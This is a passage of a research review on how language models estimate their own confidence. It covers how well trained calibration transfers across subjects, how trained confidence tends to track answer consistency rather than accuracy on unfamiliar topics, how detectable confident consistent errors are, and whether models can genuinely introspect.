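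| Law (LegalBench) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

AUROC rose by an average of 0.17 on the familiar datasets and 0.05 on the new ones, while ECE fell by 0.53 and 0.03 respectively. Accuracy hardly changed, so fewer errors don't explain these improvements.

On TruthfulQA, discrimination improved but calibration got worse. One likely reason is that agreement between samples is a useful signal in many subjects, but the same level of agreement corresponds to different accuracies in different subjects. Consistent with this explanation, when Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini on the raw agreement instead of the converted values, AUROC on the familiar datasets was about the same, but ECE was between 0.23 and 0.40. The conversion, which was fitted to the training subjects, therefore affected almost nothing but calibration.

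More varied training helped. When GPT-4.1-mini was also trained to say which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, its AUROC rose to 0.79 in medicine, 0.66 in law and 0.76 on TruthfulQA, with an ECE of 0.13 to 0.15. But training on either task alone did not reliably improve performance on the other. This suggests that the model had not learned a general sense of its own certainty, which we would expect it to use in both tasks.

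RLCR models were also less well calibrated on new datasets than on the kind they had trained on. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Its method had the lowest ECE and Brier score of those compared on TriviaQA and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but was still imperfectly calibrated on both.

Trained confidence seems to transfer better between similar tasks. Jin and colleagues lowered ECE on TriviaQA by training on PopQA, but the questions in both datasets have short factual answers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used probes on a model's activations, reports transfer between datasets that require similar reasoning. Gains from transfer between factual recall, logic and mathematics were inconsistent and depended on the model and the amount of training data.

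A confidence estimator can also be used on a model it wasn't trained on. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate confidence model and applied it to answers from other versions of the answering model. AUROC stayed between 0.87 and 0.89 across versions from different stages of the same training run. On models trained with RLCR, the transferred estimator helped at an early stage but less consistently later. Developers who update a model may therefore need to retrain its confidence estimator.

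### Accuracy nearby, consistency farther away

*LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigated what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. The study used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, medical exams and computer-generated arithmetic. It held out whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, for testing.

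Before answering, each model had to predict the probability it would give to the correct option. The researchers trained LoRA adapters and a linear probe on the model's final activations to make this prediction, while the original model answered the questions. Across models and datasets, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy on the test topics rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after. The change of format may explain part of the rise, because the untrained models wrote a percentage while the trained ones used the probe.

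The researchers then compared this trained confidence with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy on a single question is the probability of the correct option. Consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy over the M options. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.97 as the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" and two other cities 0.01 each. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. If it gave "Canberra" the 0.97 instead, accuracy would be 0.97 but consistency would still be 0.88.

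On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although accuracy was lower than that on many questions. In arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

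Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test used multiplication by a single digit, and the training set included harder multiplication as well as addition and subtraction at the same level, so a model could learn from it how well it does at such arithmetic. When the researchers tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and other exam questions, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. Models trained on those exam questions followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic.

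The same pattern appeared across 38,581 individual test questions. The less a question resembled the nearest training questions in meaning, the more confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy (correlation 0.49). However, only the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, so the evidence that confidence tracks accuracy on new questions comes mostly from artificial sums.

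The order of learning also fits their account. Models learned to follow consistency early in training. On the medical and other exam questions, they later learned their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics.

A probe at the end of the network might simply pick up the output probabilities, which determine consistency, so the researchers repeated the experiments with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency on unfamiliar topics, but in arithmetic it no longer followed accuracy much better than it followed consistency. The overall correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

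On unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence therefore seems to work much like semantic entropy, except that it needs no sampled answers. It is still useful there because consistent answers are more often right. But wrong answers, like "Sydney" above, can be just as consistent as right ones, and then they get high confidence too. Near the training data, the model can also use what it learned from the grades about its weak topics, but it has no such grades for a new subject.

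These experiments may not carry over fully to free-form answers. Multiple-choice questions include the right answer and limit the alternatives, while in free text a model might spread its probability over dozens of names. The models also had to predict their accuracy without first writing out an answer or their reasoning, and stated confidence is usually better after an answer. Larger models might be better at predicting which subjects they are weak in. Steyvers and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, but their targets were based on consistency, so their results can't show whether it would have learned anything beyond that.

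### Confident errors in free-form answers

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied confident errors in short free-form answers. They counted an error as consistent if all 15 sampled answers meant the same as the model's original wrong answer. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a science dataset.

In a comparison of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. These models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones, but it gives no reason to expect that size alone will eliminate consistent errors.

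The table shows how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The values are AUROCs averaged over four models and both datasets.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Same, plus a second model's activations | 0.92 | 0.83 |
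| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Same, plus a second model's activations | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy fails on consistent errors almost by definition, which is the weakness that diversity-oriented fine-tuning tries to fix.

A probe trained specifically to separate consistent errors from right answers, using the model's own activations, reached 0.75 on a new dataset, well above guessing. The probe had access to the answer as well as the question. The activations therefore contain some information about confident errors, although Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from the inside. The drop from 0.81 to 0.75 suggests that part of what the probes learn is specific to a subject.

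*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, and that existing remedies had limited effect. In *HACK* (2025), high-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the hallucinations on questions the models had the knowledge to answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty.

A second model helps detect confident errors because different models tend to make different ones. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made consistently, Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6%. Tan, Sun and colleagues ran the first model's answer through a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two models' scores. In one comparison, larger models from a different family helped most, but even a 3-billion-parameter model improved detection slightly. The method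 requires running a second model on every answer.

### Does confidence come from self-knowledge?

If trained confidence reflected a model's knowledge of itself, the model's own activations should predict its errors better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations for that question from either the same model or a different one.

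On the full test sets, another model's activations usually worked about as well as the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe could succeed by recognising which questions are hard for all of them. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. They take the factual advantage as evidence of privileged knowledge, perhaps from retrieving a fact from memory.

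Other researchers have claimed more directly that language models can introspect, that is, detect and report their own internal states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence so far is insufficient. They require, first, that a report depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Second, the model must represent something about those states, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A program that printed "my activations have changed" whenever a number passed a threshold could be accurate without meeting this second condition.

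Several earlier experiments fail the first condition. In one, researchers labelled sentences according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the labels. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers predicted the labels at least as well using only the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. In another experiment, models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact over a contradictory claim in the prompt. A classifier given only the embeddings of names such as "France" and "Rome" matched or beat them, possibly because the names indicate how common the subject is.

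Another experiment meets the first condition but has a different weakness. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations, and the model could sometimes detect it. Singh and colleagues repeated this with open models and added a control that changed only the prompt, which now described the model as obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported the prompt change as interference with their activations. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer option, they couldn't reliably distinguish prompt changes from activation changes. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

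None of this shows that models can't introspect, and Singh and colleagues don't claim that it does. A confidence score can also be useful without introspection. If a model has learned that questions about obscure people are hard, its low confidence on them is a helpful warning. But this cue may fail on a new subject, where something other than obscure names might make questions difficult.

Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as "first-person" metacognition, because the model appears to use a property of its own state. They did not run one test of the first condition, which is to train a second model to predict the first model's consistency from the question alone. If the second model predicted it equally well, trained confidence on unfamiliar subjects could be a learned estimate of how hard a question looks. If the first model predicted it better, that would support their interpretation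 but would not meet the second condition.
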